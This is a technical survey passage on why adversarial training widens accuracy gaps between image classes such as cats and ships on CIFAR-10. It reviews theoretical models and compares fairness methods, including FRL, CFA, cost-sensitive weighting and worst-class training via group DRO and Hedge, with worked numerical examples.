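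With three or more classes, closeness between classes can create an error gap on its own. Lee and colleagues illustrate this with three equally wide clouds in a row, where the middle class is the hardest because it has a neighbour on each side. Suppose the classes are normally distributed with centres at −3, 0 and 3 and standard deviations of 1, so the best boundaries are at −1.5 and 1.5. The clean error is 6.7% for each outer class and 13.4% for the middle one. An attack of size 0.5 raises these to 15.9% and 31.7%, which widens the gap from about 7 points to 16 without moving either boundary.

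This version of the closeness account is also incomplete. If the boundaries stayed in place, clean errors would not change, but the clean gap on CIFAR-10 tripled. A fuller explanation probably has to include the loss of fragile features. In Hu and colleagues' example, that loss halves the distance between the classes in the features the classifier still uses, and similar classes are already the closest together.

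The best evidence for closeness comes from an experiment in which Lee and colleagues trained networks on cats alongside different classes. They used TRADES to train one network on five animal classes (cat, dog, deer, horse and bird) and another on cats and four vehicle classes (airplane, ship, truck and automobile). They then tested both with Adaptive Auto Attack, a faster attack similar to AutoAttack. Cats had the lowest robust accuracy of the five classes in the first network and the highest in the second. The cat images were the same in both cases, so a fixed property of those images, such as their spread in pixel space, can't be what makes cats hard.

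In a second experiment, Lee and colleagues compared ordinary and robust training on birds paired with deer, horses and trucks, in order of increasing distance from birds. These three classes are about equally easy to tell from one another, which suggests that they have similar spreads. As distance increased, accuracy on birds rose after both kinds of training, and the accuracy gap between the two classes shrank. The extra gap that robust training added also shrank, as the corollary predicts. This experiment bears more directly than the first on why the gap widens, but it tested only three pairs.

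Lee and colleagues also studied all ten classes of CIFAR-10, representing each image by the output of the network's second-to-last layer. For each class, they measured spread as the variance of these outputs and distance as the average distance from the class's centre to the other classes' centres. Distance correlated with robust accuracy, but variance had no apparent relation to it.

That result is weaker evidence than it seems, because the measurements come from a network that had already gone through adversarial training. A network that confuses cats with dogs will place the centres of those two classes close together, so distance may partly reflect the low accuracy it is supposed to explain. The five-class experiment avoids this problem because it changes the neighbouring classes directly. The finding on variance doesn't refute Xu and colleagues, because their spread is a property of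 the input data, and a deep network can stretch or compress a class by the second-to-last layer.

Later work has mostly adopted the closeness view. *Towards Fair Class-wise Robustness* (2025) attributes the gap to some classes being closer in meaning than others, and plots cats near dogs, birds and deer and far from automobiles and trucks. *Enhancing Robust Fairness via Confusional Spectral Regularization* (2025) derives a bound on the worst class's robust error on new data. The bound depends on the robust confusion matrix, which records how often the network mistakes each class for each other class under attack. It therefore links the weakest class to particular confusions without assuming bell-shaped data, but it doesn't explain why those confusions occur.

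### Larger training radii

If attacks widen the gap by moving classes closer together, training against larger attacks should widen it further. Ma, Wang and Liu (2022) tested this in *On the Tradeoff Between Robustness and Fairness* by training networks with PGD-AT at four radii, from 4/255 to 16/255. They attacked each network at 16/255 and 20/255, at least twice the usual budget. The table gives their results for a ResNet-18 on CIFAR-10 under 20-step PGD at 16/255. The last two columns are derived from the others.

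| Training radius | Average robust accuracy | Class-wise variance | Standard deviation | Normalised standard deviation |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 4/255 | 3.5% | 10 | 3.2 | 0.89 |
| 8/255 | 11.2% | 50 | 7.1 | 0.63 |
| 12/255 | 19.4% | 98 | 9.9 | 0.51 |
| 16/255 | 22.5% | 128 | 11.3 | 0.50 |

Average robust accuracy and variance rise together. Ma and colleagues found the same trend with larger networks, with TRADES and on CIFAR-100, and concluded that average robustness trades off against fairness.

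However, most of the rise in this table occurs because the variance must be small when a network fails on almost every image. The normalised standard deviation falls, so by that measure the most strongly trained network is the fairest of the four.

Their figures for individual classes are more convincing. These come from a ResNet-50 under one-step FGSM, also at 16/255.

| Training radius | Cat | Deer | Horse | Ship | Average of all classes |
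|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 4/255 | 12.0% | 17.5% | 39.9% | 34.2% | 28.9% |
| 8/255 | 10.9% | 16.7% | 49.6% | 53.5% | 37.7% |
| 12/255 | 8.9% | 13.7% | 50.4% | 60.4% | 39.4% |
| 16/255 | 7.8% | 13.7% | 51.4% | 62.4% | 41.3% |

As the radius grew, robust accuracy rose by 28.2 points for ships and fell by 4.2 for cats. Xu and colleagues' model predicts such a fall for a hard class, whereas low averages can't produce one. This comparison is also fairer than one with ordinary training, because all four networks have already stopped relying on the most fragile patterns.

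Accuracy on cats falls by 42 images out of 1,000, which is more than sampling error would explain, though the individual steps are too small to mean much. The use of FGSM is a bigger concern, because it overestimates the weak classes' robust accuracy by an amount that could depend on the training radius. These experiments also don't show whether accuracy on cats falls at the usual test budget of 8/255.

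The one-dimensional example follows the same pattern. The table shows robust error under an attack of size 1 for three training radii.

| Training radius | Hard class | Easy class | Average |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 (ordinary training) | 25.1% | 25.5% | 25.3% |
| 0.5 | 29.4% | 17.9% | 23.7% |
| 1 | 35.2% | 10.8% | 23.0% |

The average improves by 2.3 points, and a gap of almost nothing turns into one of 24 points.

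Ma and colleagues generalised this in a linear model that lets the two classes differ in frequency, spread and distance from zero. Their main theorem is that the variance between classes rises with the training radius. They argue that a larger radius lowers the easy class's robust error and raises the hard class's. This widens the gap only if the hard class already has the higher robust error, and a strong enough attack can reverse that order. Under an attack of 1.5, the ordinary boundary in the one-dimensional example has a robust error of 43.6% on the easy class and 33.7% on the hard one. Training at 0.5 changes these to 33.8% and 38.6%, which roughly halves the gap. The theorem therefore needs an extra condition. Networks trained on CIFAR-10 seem to meet it, since cats are the weakest class from the start.

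Ma and colleagues explain why the gap grows using the case where both classes have the same spread. In that case, a constant $K$ (unrelated to the $K$ above), which they assume is positive, sets the size of the gap. But $K$ is then positive only if one class is more common than the other. If the classes are equally common, $K$ and the gap are both zero. The explanation therefore describes an imbalanced dataset, whereas CIFAR-10 is balanced. If the classes are equally common but have unequal spreads, the argument returns to Xu and colleagues' model.

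Hu and colleagues found a separate error in the proof that adversarial training gives a larger variance than ordinary training. The proof omits a step, and its final inequality is wrong for small attacks. The conclusion still holds under the theorem's assumptions, because Ma and colleagues' formulas for equal spreads show that the gap grows steadily as the training radius rises from zero.

Ma and colleagues' remedy, fairly adversarial training (FAT), adds a penalty on the variance between classes to the training objective. With $R_c$ for the average loss on attacked images of class $c$ and $\bar R$ for the average of the $R_c$, it minimises

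$$\bar R+\lambda\,\frac{1}{C}\sum_{c=1}^{C}(R_c-\bar R)^2,$$

where $\lambda$ sets the strength of the penalty. For a ResNet-18 with a training radius of 16/255 and an attack of the same size, FAT cut the variance from 128 to 106 and left average robust accuracy about the same (22.5% before, 22.8% after). A typical class therefore ended up about 10 points from the average instead of 11. At a radius of 8/255 the variance fell only from 50 to 46. Losses on the strong classes could account for part of these drops.

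Ma and colleagues support the penalty with a theorem that uses the variance between classes to bound robust error on new data. The proof replaces the total variance of the loss with the variance between class averages. This step requires the variance between class averages to be at least as large as the total, but it is normally smaller because it leaves out the variation within each class. The case for the penalty therefore rests on the experiments, where the effect was modest.

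### An unknown shift between classes

In *Towards Fairness-Aware Adversarial Learning*, Zhang and colleagues propose a different cause. They hypothesize that adversarial perturbations induce an unknown distribution shift between classes and that the network overfits as a result. A distribution shift is a difference between the data a network learns from and the data it is later given. They base their training method on this assumption but do not test it directly.

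They give two reasons for this explanation. First, ordinarily trained networks show no such gap, so the perturbations must be responsible. Second, giving weak classes more weight in training narrows the gap, which makes sense if training with equal weights had prepared the network for the wrong mixture of classes.

Neither reason favours this hypothesis over the others. The perturbations are central to every account in this debate, and the success of reweighting fits Xu and colleagues' model equally well. That model has no such shift in the class mixture, but extra weight on the hard class would still move the boundary back.

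The hypothesis is also hard to take literally, because an attack changes the images within a class but not how many there are. The CIFAR-10 test set still contains 1,000 cats and 1,000 automobiles after an attack. Attacks do harm some classes more than others, which makes equal weights a poor choice, but this looser reading of the hypothesis restates the gap instead of explaining it.

If overfitting causes the gap, classes should differ much less in accuracy on attacked training images than on attacked test images. A simple check would be to compare the two for each class at several points in training. But the gap can also widen without overfitting. It does in Xu and colleagues' calculation, which uses the exact distributions, as if the training data were unlimited, so the classifier has nothing to overfit.

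In Zhang and colleagues' Wide-ResNet, cats had the lowest clean and robust accuracy, but deer lost the most accuracy under attack. The same is true of Xu and colleagues' PGD-AT network, where the attack raised the error by 53.9 points for deer and 47.9 for cats, and where deer and dogs swap places between clean and robust error. Any explanation has to account for this reordering, and a single level of difficulty for each class can't. Closeness to the decision boundary might, if deer images are only just on the correct side, although nobody has shown that this causes the extra errors.

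### From linear models to deep networks

The Gaussian models have flat boundaries, and all but the three-cloud illustration have only two classes. Their conclusions also depend on the data being Gaussian. Hu and colleagues repeated their analysis with the Cauchy distribution, which produces extreme values far more often. When the classes differed in size, robust training always widened the clean gap in the Gaussian case, but in the Cauchy case it could leave the gap unchanged or narrow it.

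They then tested these predictions by training a linear classifier on pairs of MNIST digits and a small network on cats and dogs from CIFAR-10. They made one class up to ten times as common as the other and averaged five runs. On MNIST, the extra gap in clean accuracy from adversarial training grew with the imbalance, as the Gaussian model predicts. On CIFAR-10, it shrank to almost nothing at ratios of 5 and 10, which looks more like the Cauchy case. They also found that CIFAR-10 images are more scattered than MNIST images, which fits that reading. The experiment covers only clean accuracy and unequal class sizes, so it doesn't test the spread account directly, but it shows that a result for Gaussian classes can fail on CIFAR-10, the main dataset in this research.

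Deep networks learn their features, whereas the linear models take them as fixed. In *Identifying and Understanding Cross-Class Features in Adversarial Training*, Wei, Guo and Wang (2025) studied features that several classes share, such as the wheels of automobiles and trucks. To measure how much a network uses these features, they calculated the contribution of each last-layer feature to the correct class's score and averaged it over the attacked test images of each class. Their index of sharing is the sum of the positive cosine similarities between these averages across all pairs of classes.

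For a ResNet-18 trained at 8/255 on CIFAR-10, the index peaked at 25.6 when robust accuracy was at its highest, 47.8%. By the end of training, the index had dropped to 9.0 and robust accuracy to 42.5%. Wei and colleagues attribute the drop to how the network treats features that classes share. A wheel, for example, raises the score for "truck" as well as "automobile", which adds to the loss on an automobile image. Early in training, the network uses wheels anyway because they rule out the animals. Once the loss is low, the network can reduce it further only by dropping shared features and memorising training images, which makes it less robust to attacks on new images.

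Networks with ordinary training had a much lower index, though Wei and colleagues measured it on clean images. This suggests a link between the linear models and the closeness account. An ordinary network may tell cats from dogs by fine textures that an attack can easily overwrite. Adversarial training makes those textures useless and leaves broader features that cats and dogs share, such as a furry body on four legs. Similar classes would then lose more of their distinguishing features than dissimilar classes, and both their clean and their robust accuracy would suffer. This explanation fits the CIFAR-10 results better than any of the Gaussian models. It remains a conjecture because Wei and colleagues were explaining the late fall in average robust accuracy and did not break their results down by class.

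The late loss of shared features is less likely to explain the gap. A feature that cats and dogs share helps the network tell a cat from a ship, but not from a dog. Dropping it should therefore cause more confusion between dissimilar classes, but Lee and colleagues found that attacked cat images are mostly misclassified as similar animals. Wei and colleagues' theory can't show whether this loss causes the gap, because its three classes have identical statistics. Each class has one feature of its own and shares one with each of the others. Above a certain training radius, the classifier stops using the shared features for all three classes alike, even though they would make it more robust.

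Memorisation may affect some classes more than others. *Regularizing Hard Examples Improves Adversarial Robustness* (2026) reports that networks in adversarial training learn hard examples mainly by memorising them, which raises clean accuracy but lowers robust accuracy. Removing those examples from the training set increased robust accuracy. If many of the hard examples are cats and deer, memorisation could be a concrete mechanism for the overfitting that Zhang and colleagues propose. Removing hard examples would then also take training images away from the classes that most need protection, so average robust accuracy could rise while robust accuracy for cats falls.

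## Class weights and training radii set from measured errors

The earliest remedies for the gap adjust class weights, training radii or both. After each pass through the data (an epoch), the training program measures the error of every class and applies a fixed formula to set them for the next epoch.

### Cost-sensitive weighting

Engineers have long given rare classes higher weights to make up for their lack of images. Benz and colleagues applied the idea to classes that have low accuracy but are not rare. Every class starts with a weight of 1. After each epoch, the weight falls by 0.05 for classes with above-average accuracy and rises by 0.05 for all others.

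With a ResNet-56 on CIFAR-10, this cut the gap in robust accuracy between the weakest class and the average from more than 30 points to about 15. Robust accuracy on cats rose by about 7 points, but the average fell from 48.8% to 40.2%, so more than half of the reduction in the gap came from the lower average.

Li and Liu found a similar trade-off under AutoAttack. Cost-sensitive weighting raised a ResNet-18's worst-class robust accuracy from 21.7% with plain TRADES to 29.2%, but lowered average robust accuracy from 48.64% to 40.32%. The other nine classes must have lost an average of at least ten points. Average clean accuracy also fell, from 82.1% to 76.3%.

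The weighting rule itself explains much of this. It uses the same step of 0.05 whether a class is one point above the average or twenty, and a strong class keeps losing weight until its accuracy drops to the average. The rule therefore pulls strong classes down as steadily as it lifts weak ones. (Ma and colleagues' variance penalty also counts against a class for being above the average.)

Choosing the weights by hand is also hard. In ordinary training, Benz and colleagues raised the weight of the cat class and left the other classes at 1. A weight of 10 raised clean accuracy on cats by only 0.4 points, from 83.7% to 84.1%, while the average over all classes fell from 92.9% to 90.8%. A weight of 100 raised accuracy on cats to 97.0%, but the average fell to 60.9%.

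Li and Liu varied only one of the ten class weights in TRADES, the weight for cats, where an equal share of the total is 0.10. As cats' share rose from 0.05 to 0.15, worst-class robust accuracy rose a lot and the average barely fell, though part of that gain came from bringing cats up from half an equal share. From 0.15 to 0.25, both worst-class and average accuracy fell, probably because another class had become the weakest.

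### Fair Robust Learning

Fair Robust Learning (FRL), the method that Xu and colleagues proposed, uses steps that grow with the size of a class's shortfall. It also treats two kinds of error separately. As in TRADES, the robust error of class $i$ is its clean error plus its boundary error, which is the share of images that the network gets right until someone attacks them:

$$R_{\text{rob}}(i) = R_{\text{clean}}(i) + R_{\text{bndy}}(i).$$

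In the PGD-AT network, cats have the highest clean error and deer the highest boundary error, so a single weight on robust error would suit neither class well.

FRL minimises the average robust error under two constraints for every class, where a bar marks the average over all classes:

$$R_{\text{clean}}(i)-\bar R_{\text{clean}} \le \tau_1, \qquad R_{\text{bndy}}(i)-\bar R_{\text{bndy}} \le \tau_2.$$

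The tolerances $\tau_1$ and $\tau_2$ were 5 or 7 percentage points in the experiments. To enforce the constraints, FRL turns each one into a penalty with its own Lagrange multiplier, a number that sets the price of violating it:

$$\bar R_{\text{clean}}+\bar R_{\text{bndy}}+\sum_i \phi_i\big(R_{\text{clean}}(i)-\bar R_{\text{clean}}-\tau_1\big)^+ +\sum_i \psi_i\big(R_{\text{bndy}}(i)-\bar R_{\text{bndy}}-\tau_2\big)^+$$

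The plus sign means that a class within the tolerance adds nothing. Training starts from a network that has already been through adversarial training, with all multipliers at zero, and then repeats these steps:

1. Measure the clean and boundary error of each class on a validation set of 300 images per class, taken from the training data.
2. Increase $\phi_i$ by a step size $\alpha$ times the amount by which class $i$ exceeds the clean-error tolerance. Do the same for $\psi_i$ with boundary error.
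3. Train the network for another epoch with the new multipliers.
4. Stop once every class meets both constraints.

Xu and colleagues call this version Reweight. A second version, Remargin, responds to high boundary error by enlarging the class's training radius instead of its weight:

$$\epsilon_i \leftarrow \epsilon_i\,\exp\big(\alpha\,(R_{\text{bndy}}(i)-\tau_2)\big)$$

The radius can grow to at most 16/255, twice the usual budget. A third version combines the two.

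### One update, worked through

If cats have a clean error of 32.8%, the average is 15.5%, and the tolerance and the paper's step size are both 0.05, the excess is 0.328 − 0.155 − 0.05 = 0.123. The multiplier therefore grows by 0.05 × 0.123, or about 0.006. At the start, the clean error of each of the ten classes has a weight of 0.1 in the average. The new multiplier raises the weight for cats to about 0.1055, and at that rate it would take 18 rounds to double.

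The radius also changes slowly. For the class with the highest boundary error, 55.9%, the formula multiplies the radius by exp(0.05 × 0.509) = 1.026 each round. At that rate, the radius would take about 28 rounds to grow from 8/255 to the cap of 16/255.

The Remargin formula, as printed, also leaves out the average boundary error, so the radius grows for every class with a boundary error above 5%. Even the radius for automobiles, which have a boundary error of 28.2%, would grow by 1.2% per round. If the formula subtracted the average of 40.9%, as the constraint does, the worst class's radius would grow by only 0.5% per round.

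FRL takes a lot of computation because every round requires an epoch of adversarial training and an attack on the validation images. The steps also get smaller as a class improves, and Xu and colleagues cut the step size tenfold after every 40 epochs. If the excess for cats never changed, the multiplier would reach 0.25 after 40 rounds but only 0.27 after 80. Zhang and colleagues ran FRL for 80 epochs when they later used it as a baseline.

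A larger step size would be faster but amplify measurement noise. With 300 validation images per class, that noise is as large as the 5-point tolerance. Every round uses the same images, so the noise doesn't average out.

### Why FRL enlarges the radius

Xu and colleagues added Remargin because extra weight on boundary error did little to improve robustness. In a test on the deer class, they raised this weight to as much as 4.5 times the weight for other classes. The boundary error for deer fell, but the clean error rose, probably because the boundary term, which is the consistency term from TRADES, ignores the label. When they instead multiplied the training radius for deer by up to 2.5, boundary and robust error fell without a rise in clean error.

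The table gives the main CIFAR-10 results for a ResNet-18 with tolerances of 5 points. All figures are error rates in percent, and all attacks use PGD.

| Method | Average clean | Worst clean | Worst boundary | Average robust | Worst robust |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| PGD-AT | 15.5 | 33.8 | 55.9 | 56.4 | 82.7 |
| TRADES (factor 6) | 19.6 | 39.1 | 49.5 | 49.3 | 77.6 |
| FRL, Reweight | 16.0 | 22.5 | 54.2 | 57.6 | 73.3 |
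| FRL, Remargin | 16.9 | 24.9 | 50.6 | 51.9 | 75.5 |
| FRL, both | 17.0 | 26.8 | 44.5 | 52.7 | 69.5 |

Reweight reduced clean error most, and the combination reduced robust error most, cutting the worst class from 82.7% with PGD-AT to 69.5%. The average robust error was also lower than with PGD-AT. But FRL uses the TRADES loss, and compared with TRADES at a factor of 6, its worst-class robust error was 8.1 points lower and its average robust error 3.4 points higher. None of the FRL runs on CIFAR-10 met either constraint on the test images. In the best run, the worst class's clean error was still 9.8 points above the average, nearly twice the tolerance.

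On SVHN, the combination lowered the worst-class robust error from 73.7% with PGD-AT to 64.0%, and the average robust error from 46.4% to 43.9%. Average clean error also fell, from 9.4% to 7.7%. Xu and colleagues suggest that this is because the worst class improved so much.

Three other groups have since retested FRL on CIFAR-10 with stronger attacks, all using small ResNet-18 networks. One group, Wei, Wang and colleagues (2023), compared FRL with their own method in *CFA*. The figures are robust accuracies in percent.

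| Retest | TRADES, average | TRADES, worst | FRL, average | FRL, worst |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Li and Liu | 48.64 | 21.7 | 45.94 | 26.1 |
| *DAFA* | 49.80 | 21.3 | 44.68 | 25.8 |
| Wei and colleagues | 48.3 | 21.7 | 45.9 | 25.4 |

FRL's gain in worst-class accuracy is similar across the retests, at about four points, half the gain in the original PGD figures. The loss in average accuracy varies more, from 2.4 to 5.1 points. FRL did better on a larger network, WideResNet-34-10, where Li and Liu measured a rise in worst-class accuracy from 20.9% to 28.6% and a 2.2-point drop in average accuracy. Cost-sensitive weighting reached 29.4% on the worst class with the same network, but its average accuracy was almost six points lower than FRL's.

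The larger radius contributed little in these tests. Adding Remargin to Reweight raised worst-class accuracy by 0.7 points on Li and Liu's small network and 1.5 on the large one, both within sampling error. An independent replication, *[Re] An Implementation of Fair Robust Learning*, also confirmed the benefit of reweighting but found that larger radii did not make the weakest classes more robust. The replication used a much smaller network and dataset with little tuning, so it is weak evidence on its own.

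### Smaller radii for weak classes

CFA (class-wise calibrated fair adversarial training) gives weak classes a smaller radius, the opposite of Remargin. Wei and colleagues support this with a model in which each point has one robust feature, equal to +1 or −1, and several fragile ones. The robust feature matches the label more often in the easy class than in the hard one. A number $w$ controls how much the classifier relies on the robust feature, and a larger training radius leads to a larger $w$.

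Suppose the robust feature is right 85% of the time in the easy class and 70% in the hard class, and there is one fragile feature with a mean of 0.4 (or −0.4) and a standard deviation of 1. Increasing the training radius from 0 to 0.2 then raises $w$ from 1.55 to 3.09. The table shows the effect on accuracy under a test attack of 0.8.

| Training radius | Hard class, clean | Easy class, clean | Hard class, robust | Easy class, robust |
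|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 72.0% | 84.7% | 62.0% | 74.7% |
| 0.2 | 70.1% | 85.0% | 69.8% | 84.7% |

The hard class loses clean accuracy, and Wei and colleagues proved that it always gains less robust accuracy than the easy class and that its clean accuracy peaks at a lower $w$. But the hard class's robust accuracy still rises with the radius, so the model gives no reason to expect that a smaller radius would make a hard class more robust.

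Wei and colleagues trained eight PGD-AT networks on CIFAR-10 with radii from 2/255 to 16/255 and attacked all of them at the usual 8/255. Around epochs 101 to 120, when average robust accuracy was highest, easy classes became more robust as the training radius grew, but birds, cats and deer became less robust once it passed 8/255. Ma and colleagues had seen a similar fall for cats, but only under much larger attacks. At the end of training, larger radii helped every class, which Wei and colleagues attribute to less overfitting. They argue that FRL's larger radii work for the same reason.

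They also varied the TRADES factor $\beta$, the weight of the consistency term, from 1 to 8. A larger factor made easy classes more robust with little loss of clean accuracy, but for hard classes it greatly reduced clean accuracy and improved robustness only slightly.

CFA therefore sets both values for each class $k$ after every epoch, using the class's robust accuracy on the training images, $t_k$:

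$$\epsilon_k = (\lambda_1+t_k)\,\epsilon, \qquad \beta_k=(\lambda_2+t_k)\,\beta.$$

With $\lambda_1$ = 0.5 and a base radius of 8/255, a class with 30% training accuracy gets a radius of 6.4/255, and one with 80% gets 10.4/255. If a radius is too small, training accuracy on the class rises and the formula enlarges the radius again. A change in accuracy has its full effect in the next epoch because these values, unlike FRL's multipliers, don't build up over many rounds.

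CFA also divides the TRADES loss by $1+\beta_k$ so that the weights of its two terms add up to one. With $\lambda_2$ = 0.5 and a base factor of 6, the clean term has a weight of 17% for the class at 30% and 11% for the class at 80%. Training therefore puts more weight on clean accuracy for weak classes.

### Averaging only the fairer checkpoints

The third part of CFA addresses fluctuations in worst-class accuracy during training. In one PGD-AT run, average robust accuracy fell from 53.2% at epoch 108 to 52.6% at epoch 110, while worst-class accuracy rose from 23.5% to 28.1%. Neighbouring checkpoints often differed by nearly 10 points in worst-class accuracy but by less than one point in average accuracy.

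CFA includes a checkpoint in its weight average only if the checkpoint's worst-class robust accuracy on a validation set is at least 20%, whereas ordinary weight averaging includes every checkpoint. The validation set has 100 images per class, so a measurement near the threshold has a margin of error of about 8 points. The rule can therefore reject very unfair checkpoints but can't reliably distinguish a checkpoint at 18% from one at 22%.

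The table shows what each part adds to TRADES under AutoAttack. Results for the full method and the rows with ordinary averaging are means ± standard deviations over five runs.

| Training | Average robust accuracy | Worst class |
|---|---|---|
| TRADES | 48.3% | 21.7 ± 0.5% |
| With class-specific radii | 48.4% | 22.5% |
| With class-specific $\beta$ | 48.9% | 23.5% |
| With both | 49.2% | 23.8% |
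| With ordinary weight averaging | 49.7% | 24.2 ± 0.6% |
| With gated weight averaging | 49.4% | 25.1% |
| Full CFA | 50.1% | 26.5 ± 0.4% |
| FRL with ordinary weight averaging | 46.1% | 25.6 ± 0.4% |

Most of CFA's 4.8-point gain comes from weight averaging. Ordinary averaging alone adds 2.5 points and the gated version adds 3.4, so the class-specific settings contribute the remaining 1.4 points, or 14 test images. CFA's clearest advantage over FRL is its average accuracy, which is four points higher for about the same worst-class accuracy. But CFA reduces clean accuracy from 82.3% to 80.4%.

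These figures come from the checkpoint with the highest sum of average and worst-class robust accuracy. At the end of training, worst-class accuracy was 21.5% with CFA, 20.7% with TRADES and ordinary averaging, and 24.5% with FRL and ordinary averaging. CFA's lead on the worst class therefore depends on which checkpoint is used.

*DAFA* confirms the CIFAR-10 result, with 27.6% for CFA and 21.3% for TRADES without weight averaging. But neither FRL nor CFA has done much where the worst class has almost no robustness. On CIFAR-100, the worst class scored 1.3% with TRADES, 1.8% with FRL and 1.7% with CFA, with standard deviations as large as 1.25 points. On STL-10, all three were between 7.7% and 7.9%. Wei and colleagues report a small gain on Tiny-ImageNet, a reduced version of ImageNet, where the weakest fifth of the classes rose from 4.1% with ordinary averaging to 5.5%.

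### Should a weak class have a larger or a smaller radius?

*DAFA* agrees with FRL on the radius. Lee and colleagues trained three networks to tell birds from cats, giving the two classes the same radius or different ones. When the radii differed, the class with the larger radius had higher clean and robust accuracy. They attribute this to the network learning to assign a wider region around each training image to that class, which pushes the boundary towards the other class.

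The evidence for CFA doesn't contradict this, because the eight networks each used one radius for all classes, and a larger radius for every class gives cats no advantage over dogs. The theoretical model can't settle the question either, because its classifier has no offset term and so can't shift its boundary towards one class.

Class-specific radii alone raised accuracy on the worst class from 21.7% to 22.5% in CFA, which gave weak classes smaller radii, and from 21.3% to 23.6% in *DAFA*, which gave them larger ones. These results may conflict partly because Wei and colleagues report the best checkpoint, while *DAFA* averages the last five epochs, and larger radii help most late in training. Neither gain is much larger than the noise, so whether weak classes get larger or smaller radii may also matter less than either group assumes.

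### Past errors and worst-case weights

Cost-sensitive weighting, FRL and CFA all choose the next epoch's settings from errors the network has already made. Zhang and colleagues object that class errors can shift quickly from one random batch of images to the next, so the last epoch's errors may be a poor guide. At a batch size of 128, an epoch on CIFAR-10 updates the network almost 400 times with the same class settings.

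Errors measured on training images may also be a poor guide to errors on test images. *Enhancing Robust Fairness via Confusional Spectral Regularization* reports that the weakest class can differ between the training and test sets, and that fine-tuning with FRL made the two class rankings agree less. CFA is more exposed to this problem than FRL because it sets its radii from training accuracy, while FRL uses validation images.

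*Towards Fair Class-wise Robustness* criticises most of these methods for setting class weights by heuristics or intuition, without a theoretical guarantee. FRL is a partial exception, because its multipliers come from a constrained optimisation problem. But as long as a class violates its constraint, raising its multiplier always increases the penalty. No finite multiplier maximises the penalty, so FRL can only raise the multiplier step by step.

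None of the three methods computes the class weights that would be worst for the current network. If the weights can't be negative and must add up to one, that calculation is easy because all the weight goes to the class with the highest loss. Training would then use only cats until another class had a higher loss.

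## Training for the worst class as a two-player game

Distributionally robust optimisation (DRO) minimises the expected loss under the worst distribution in a chosen set, the uncertainty set, instead of under the training distribution. Sagawa, Hashimoto and colleagues (2019), in *Distributionally Robust Neural Networks for Group Shifts*, studied group DRO, where the set contains every mixture of some predefined groups of data. If the groups are classes, and $R_c(\theta)$ is the average loss on attacked images of class $c$, the problem is

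$$\min_{\theta}\;\max_{q\in\Delta_C}\;\sum_{c=1}^{C} q_c\,R_c(\theta).$$

The simplex $\Delta_C$ is the set of nonnegative class weights that sum to one. Ordinary adversarial training fixes every weight at $1/C$, whereas group DRO uses the weights that are worst for the current network.

The worst weights put all the weight on the class with the highest loss, because a weighted average can't exceed its largest term. With three classes at losses of 0.4, 0.7 and 1.2, this raises the weighted loss from 0.77 under equal weights to 1.2. The inner maximum is therefore $\max_c R_c(\theta)$, and group DRO over the full simplex is the same as minimising the loss of the worst class.

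### The worst-class optimum for two Gaussian classes

In the one-dimensional example with a wide (hard) class and a narrow (easy) one, an attack of size 0.5 moves the centres to 1.5 and −1.5. Moving the boundary left lowers the hard class's error and raises the easy class's, so the larger of the two is smallest where they are equal. That happens where the boundary $b$ is the same number of standard deviations from both centres:

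$$\frac{1.5-b}{2}=b+1.5,\qquad b=-0.5.$$

The boundary is then one standard deviation from each centre, and both classes have a robust error of 15.9%.

| Training minimises | Boundary | Hard class, robust error | Easy class, robust error | Average robust error |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Average error | −0.08 | 21.5% | 7.8% | 14.6% |
| Worst-class error | −0.5 | 15.9% | 15.9% | 15.9% |

The hard class gains 5.6 points and the easy class loses 8.1, so the average gets worse by 1.3. The clean errors also move closer together, from 14.9% and 2.8% to 10.6% and 6.7%.

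Fixed weights of 2/3 for the hard class and 1/3 for the easy one would lead to the same boundary. At −0.5 the easy cloud is twice as dense as the hard one, so the hard class needs twice the weight to keep the boundary there. If all the weight were on the hard class, the best classifier would label every point as hard. The easy class would then become the worst and get all the weight, and the next classifier would label every point as easy. An algorithm that always trains only on the current worst class can swing between these extremes without settling on the right mixture. Sagawa and colleagues saw this kind of instability in an earlier group DRO method that picked the worst group at each step.

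They also proved that if the loss is convex in the model's parameters, some fixed weights always reproduce the group DRO solution. For non-convex losses, such as those of neural networks, these weights may not exist. Even when they do, finding them requires solving the DRO problem first, which helps explain why hand-chosen class weights work so poorly.

### The Hedge rule and WAT

Li and Liu's worst-class adversarial training (WAT) treats the problem as a repeated game. One player trains the network to lower the loss, and the other sets the class weights to raise it. The second player uses Hedge, an online learning rule that gradually shifts weight towards the options that have worked best so far.

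The options are the $K$ classes and one extra, numbered 0, whose payoff is the average loss over all classes. Training starts with a weight of $1/(K+1)$ on each option. Every epoch then has three steps:

1. Train the network on the weighted sum of the class losses and the average loss, using the TRADES loss throughout.
2. Measure the loss of each class, and the average, on held-back validation images.
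3. Recompute the weights from all the validation losses so far.

With $f^i$ for the network after epoch $i$ and $\eta$ for the step size, the new weights are

$$w_k^{t+1}=\frac{\exp\big(\eta\sum_{i=1}^{t}L_k^{\text{val}}(f^i)\big)}{\sum_{j=0}^{K}\exp\big(\eta\sum_{i=1}^{t}L_j^{\text{val}}(f^i)\big)}.$$

Adding the average as option 0 doesn't change the worst case, since an average can't exceed its largest term. But it gives every class a share of whatever weight the average holds. On CIFAR-10, each class starts with 1/11 directly and 1/110 through the average, or a tenth in total. This protection weakens during training, because a class whose loss stays above the average keeps gaining weight relative to option 0.

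If one class's loss stays 0.4 higher than another's, Hedge with a step size of 0.1 gives it exp(0.1 × 0.4 × 20) = 2.2 times the other's weight after 20 epochs and 55 times after 100. FRL would also take about 20 epochs to double the weight for cats, but it adds to the weight rather than multiplying it.

Hedge's sum also gives the first epoch as much influence as the latest. If the second class then became the weaker one by 0.4, the two weights would take another 20 epochs to become equal again. WAT therefore avoids sudden swings in the weights but reacts slowly when the weakest class changes.

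### What the theory guarantees

Li and Liu proved a bound on the losses after $T$ epochs:

$$\max_k\min_t L_k^{\text{val}}(f^t)\;\le\;\frac1T\sum_{t=1}^{T}\sum_{k=0}^{K}w_k^t L_k^{\text{val}}(f^t)+\frac{\log(K+1)}{T\eta}.$$

The left-hand side of the bound takes the lowest loss that any checkpoint achieves on each class, then the maximum over classes, so it can be lower than the worst-class loss of every checkpoint. Suppose one checkpoint has a loss of 0.3 on cats and 0.7 on dogs, and another has the reverse. The left-hand side is 0.3, but both networks have a worst-class loss of 0.7. A useful guarantee would bound the worst-class loss of a single network, by taking the maximum over classes first and then the minimum over checkpoints. The printed rule for choosing WAT's final network uses the same order as the bound, so it could select a checkpoint that does well on one difficult class and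 badly on another.

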